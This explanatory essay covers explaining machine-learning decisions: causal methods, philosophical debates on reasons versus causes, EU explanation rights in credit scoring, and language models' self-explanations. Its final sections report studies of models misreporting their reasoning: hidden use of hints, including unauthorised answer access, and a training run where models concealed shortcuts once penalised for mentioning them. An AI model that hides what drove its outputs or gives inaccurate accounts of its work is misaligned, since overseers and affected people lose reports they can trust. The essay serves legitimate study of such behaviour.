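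Some machine-learning methods are designed to find causes. In *double machine learning*, one model predicts who receives a treatment from their other characteristics, and another predicts the outcome from those characteristics. Researchers then estimate the treatment's effect from how the two models' prediction errors are related. But someone has to supply the causal graph first, and learning graphs from data is unreliable. In one test, a method found a true causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. Buijsman therefore thinks researchers need to test graphs learned from data with real interventions. Boge and Mosig recommend something similar for attribution scores.

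### The call to move beyond explainable AI

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues urged researchers to stop trying to explain black-box models to users with tools like LIME and SHAP. They argue that these tools by default explain the model rather than the world, that users confuse the two, and that correlations inside a model can look like causes. In their view, without separate evidence about causes, attributions can at best suggest hypotheses.

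The pneumonia and suppressor cases support these claims about the world. (Haufe co-wrote the paper, so its support for Haufe and colleagues' argument about suppressors is not independent.) But Boge and Mosig also treat attributions as a source of hypotheses, and they conclude that scientists should test those hypotheses rather than give up on explanation.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining a model with a second, simpler model is paradoxical. Like Rudin, they hold that a perfect match would make one model unnecessary. An imperfect match, they say, would require a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. But an engineer can measure where two models differ without building a third. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to answer some questions about models without attribution scores, so the impossibility theorems don't justify giving up on such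 questions either.

Instead, Afroogh and colleagues mainly want qualified experts to check outputs and certify systems. They compare this to acetaminophen, a painkiller that people have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. The philosopher Alex London has similarly argued that accuracy should come first in medicine, which often relies on treatments without a robust causal explanation. Mattioli and Pelillo's *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) contrasts London's view with Boge and Mosig's demand for testable causal hypotheses.

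Some evidence suggests that explanations are a poor safeguard. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. The explanations didn't help them notice the bias. Afroogh and colleagues admit that expert checks have weaknesses too, because experts can be biased, slow down the use of new systems and act as gatekeepers for powerful interests.

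Their proposal also changes less than its title suggests. Developers could keep using SHAP and LIME to study and debug models, under the name "Model-Centered Interpretability", as long as they don't claim to explain the world.

Certification can help a hospital decide whether to rely on a model, but it isn't a substitute for explaining an output. Our applicant could accept that experts have certified the lender's model and still want to know whether an income of 40 would have been enough. The lender could find out by running the model once more.

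## Whether the asker wants a cause or a reason

Rerunning the lender's model could show our applicant that an income of 40 would have been enough, but not whether it was reasonable to refuse someone who earns 30. A loan officer who refused the applicant in person would probably give a reason, such as that someone with this income can't safely carry a debt of 10. No officer would describe which of their neurons had fired. That might be a complete causal explanation of the refusal, but the applicant could do nothing with it.

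Philosophers developed most accounts of scientific explanation for things like eclipses and expanding mercury, which have causes but no reasons. If people who ask about a model's output want reasons, the analogy with scientific explanation may lead researchers to answer the wrong question.

### Why a causal story may not justify an output

The comparison with neurons comes from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose argument Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. People who call for "interpretable" AI may want to understand a prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it, and it is often unclear which. Krishnan argues that understanding the inner workings doesn't provide the justification. An input sets off a chain of calculations in a neural network, and the steps in that chain need not correspond to considerations for or against the output.

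In the loan model, the steps correspond to such considerations, because income counts for the applicant and debt counts against. But a weight of 0.3 between two nodes of the mammogram network doesn't count for or against anything a radiologist would recognise.

Krishnan also argues that interpretability is only a means to other ends, which people can often reach without it. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses several of these ends, including justified trust. For this one, Krishnan appeals to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. On this view, a lender can be justified in believing an accurate model's predictions without understanding any of them. Buijsman objects that a model can be reliable in general but not for unusual applicants. Software can flag those applicants, but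 it can't identify which predictions about them have a sensible basis.

Another goal is fairness. Buijsman mostly agrees with Krishnan that people can find a lot of discrimination by examining a model's outcomes and training data.

Krishnan and Buijsman disagree more about disputes between a person and a model. Krishnan suggests finding out which indicators the person and the model each used. If they used different ones and still reached the same conclusion, that conclusion is more likely to be right. Buijsman replies that this doesn't help much when they use the same indicators and disagree. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve our applicant and learns that the model also used only income and debt. The officer still can't tell who is right. Learning that the model counts debt double is more useful, because the officer can then ask whether people with large debts really default that much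 more often. Buijsman points out that people settle disputes by asking each other for reasons, and doubts that a list of indicators is a good substitute.

An interventionist would also explain the score by saying that the model counts debt double. So a causal explanation can be used in an argument about reasons if it is about income and debt instead of individual weights.

Buijsman makes a related point about an example from Alex London, who thinks accuracy should come first in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, but they could still say why they prescribed it, for instance because it had helped earlier patients. A diagnostic model does part of the doctor's job, so we should compare it with the doctor rather than the aspirin.

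### Explaining a model by beliefs and goals

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) proposes explaining a model's decisions the way officials explain theirs. A council that bans tall buildings might say it believes the ban is necessary to protect the area's recreational facilities, which it wants to preserve. This explanation cites a belief and a goal, and nobody asks the council to also describe what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks an explanation of this form is often enough to judge whether a machine's decision was justified.

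The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can predict it from physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the *intentional stance*. This last way is by far the easiest for a chess program. Anyone who assumes that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can rank the legal moves and expect it to choose one near the top. Zerilli claims only that something can play the role of a belief when we predict what programs do, not that programs literally have beliefs.

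One of Zerilli's examples is a network that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Its goal is to assign risk scores, and its beliefs are the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, such as "if the offence is more serious than 8 out of 10 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high". With a few rules like this, anyone can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. If one of the rules linked Hispanic heritage to high risk, a prisoner could also bring a legal challenge to the score without knowing anything about the network's layers.

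Zerilli cares most that an explanation is short and predicts the system's behaviour significantly better than chance. An explanation that does both without mentioning beliefs would be just as good. This is close to Buijsman's earlier demand for a rule that covers changed cases. Zerilli adds that the person judging the decision must supply the standards, such as those of competent chess, fair sentencing or prudent lending. For example, "there was snow in the picture, so it must be a wolf" shows how the husky classifier went wrong only because we already know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

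Zerilli mainly argues that people accept intentional explanations from judges and council members, whose brains are at least as hard to follow as a neural network, so they should normally accept them from machines that do the same jobs. In *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, Halina (2023) also connects intentional explanation with cases where AI replaces human decision-makers, and contrasts it with mechanistic explanation.

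Zerilli thinks people need a deeper explanation in four kinds of case:

- The short explanation doesn't predict the system reliably.
- The system is so simple that what it does hardly counts as deciding. By this test, our lender should just give the applicant the formula.
- People know the system's reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. The pneumonia model is an example, since its reason for rating patients with asthma as safer made sense only to someone who knew how the hospital treated them. Sometimes nobody knows what lies behind a correlation, and then even a detailed account of the system may not settle whether to rely on it.
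- The system has malfunctioned, or engineers want to improve it.

### Reasons that made no difference

Suppose another lender's program has a bug that makes it refuse every application that arrives on a Friday, and our applicant applies on a Friday. A clerk who doesn't know about the bug looks at the file and writes a letter saying that an income of 30 is too low for a debt of 10. That may be a good reason to refuse the loan, but it isn't why the program refused it, because the program would also have refused someone with an income of 100 that day. The letter is a rationalisation, even though the clerk wrote it honestly.

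The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. He argued that the reason they acted on is the one that caused the action. If so, people who ask for the reason behind a decision are already asking for a cause, although not one described in terms of neurons.

Zerilli accepts much of this. We can call an action justified only if we know that the factors someone cites were "in fact operative", and Zerilli uses prediction to check this. The clerk's letter fails the check because it wrongly implies that an income of 100 would have been enough.

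However, an explanation can predict well and still cite a factor that played no part in the decision, like the loan officer's belief about the south side of town. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation that cites race might predict the scores accurately. Zerilli calls this explanation misleading to some degree but still valuable, since it points to a real correlation. That seems too generous if the prisoner wants to know what the model used. Changing only the prisoner's race would expose the mistake, because the score would stay the same.

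People's own explanations often fail such tests. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that experts regularly make good decisions and then rationalise them. It cites Bilalić and colleagues, who tracked the eye movements of chess experts who had already found one solution to a problem. The experts said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first.

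If people's stated reasons are a poor guide to what moved them, it is harder to argue that we should hold machines to the same standard as people. We could tolerate the same from machines, or we could expect more of them because they are easier to check, since an engineer can rerun a model with one input changed and can't do that with a judge.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means for credit scores.

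A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. But the score and other information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

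The Court of Justice held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out rationalisations. If the real assessment differed from the one the company described to her, the company has to explain the difference.

The Court also held that a complex formula, or a description of every step, is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The deductive explanation that Erasmus and colleagues gave for the mammogram network would therefore fail. "Income minus twice the debt" might pass, since it is simple. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

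An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, so that the customer could check the explanation. This included the formula, her value for each factor, and the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. If a company thinks some of the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to a court or a regulator, which decides how much the person may see. So the applicant may have to rely on someone else to check that the explanation is true.

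*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk systems, including most that score people's credit. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

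The applicant's "why" had four possible meanings, and the two rights cover them unevenly:

| What the applicant may be asking | The GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Article 86 of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs mattered, and how much? | The company must make clear which data it used and how | The "main elements" of the decision probably include the most important inputs |
| What would have changed the output? | An answer to this may be enough for a credit profile | The article doesn't mention it |
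| How did the model compute the score? | The company must describe the procedure and principles, but not every step | The organisation must describe the system's role in the decision |
| Was the refusal justified? | The company need not show this, but must tell people enough to contest the decision | The article doesn't require a justification |

According to the Court, people need to understand "the reasons which led to" a decision before they can contest it. That phrase combines the two sides of the philosophical dispute, because it refers only to reasons that had an effect. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), also wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively. An essay from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect, partly because the GDPR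 already contains an equivalent right.

It is also unclear when people will be able to use Article 86. An Austrian government guide, *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), told consumers they would have the right from 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act began to apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed parts of the Act. It did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, people may be unable to rely on it before then.

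If a high-risk system is already in use when those rules take effect, the amended Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that kept an old model unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right doesn't depend on any of these dates.

### When a model explains itself

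A language model can answer the applicant's question directly, and its answer usually sounds like a person giving reasons. Zerilli wrote about simpler systems and assumed they were not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That assumption is less safe for language models, whose explanations can also be wrong without any intent to deceive.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used attribution graphs. When they asked the model to add 36 and 59, it reached the right answer, 95, by two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these were enough to identify the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5.

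The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how people learn to add at school, and the training data contain many such explanations. The model had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can affect the answer. Engineers can test whether it does by editing the reasoning. If a model has written "carry the 1", they can change this to "carry the 2" and see whether the answer becomes 105.

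Even when written reasoning affects the answer, it can leave out something else that did. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1:

1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and recorded its answers.
2. They asked the same questions again with a hint added. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another was a message that revealed the answer and said that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.
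3. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint.

On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

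These models date from early 2025, and the hints were designed so that a model might not mention them. Explanations of more ordinary answers can be more informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, one of the 2026 studies that use counterfactual simulation, found that models' explanations of their answers help observers predict how the models will answer altered questions. Training models to explain themselves doesn't guarantee this, as the false counterfactuals in *Would this change your answer?* showed.

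Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had mostly gone away. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

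### What would make a self-report an explanation

Whether a model's account of itself explains its output depends on the standard for explanation. Mechanists require the account to describe the process that produced the output. Interventionists, and Zerilli for the most part, require it to predict what the model would do in changed cases. Someone who wants a justification needs good grounds for the output, wherever they come from.

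| Standard | "I carried the 1" | Reasoning that leaves out a decisive hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the mechanism | No | At best in part |
| Predicts changed cases | Yes, for sums that the model gets right | Not when someone removes the hint |
| Justifies the output | Yes | Only if the argument is sound without the hint |

The story about carrying does surprisingly well by the last two standards. It correctly predicts that the model will answer 94 if someone changes 59 to 58, and it shows that 95 is the right answer. It is a worse guide to the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, but a model that combines a bad estimate with the correct last digit could just as easily get 105, so an engineer who believed the story would look for the wrong kind of error.

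Most people who ask about a sum would be satisfied with the justification, since they want to know whether 95 is correct and can check the working themselves. The same is true of a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

A loan applicant, by contrast, can't check the answer in this way. Suppose a lender lets a language model decide on applications and copies the model's written reasons into its letters. One such reason might be that the applicant's debt is too high for their income, which is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. If the model had actually responded to the applicant's name, the applicant would have grounds to sue but wouldn't learn of them from the letter. The letter would also fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it would not describe the procedure that the lender actually applied.

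Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the lender shouldn't assume the model's explanation is correct. The lender could submit the same application several times under different names, and then with smaller debts. If the decision changes with the name, or stays the same however small the debt, the letter is wrong. If the decision depends on the debt and not on the name, the letter has passed a useful test, but the lender would still have to explain why that much debt is too much.
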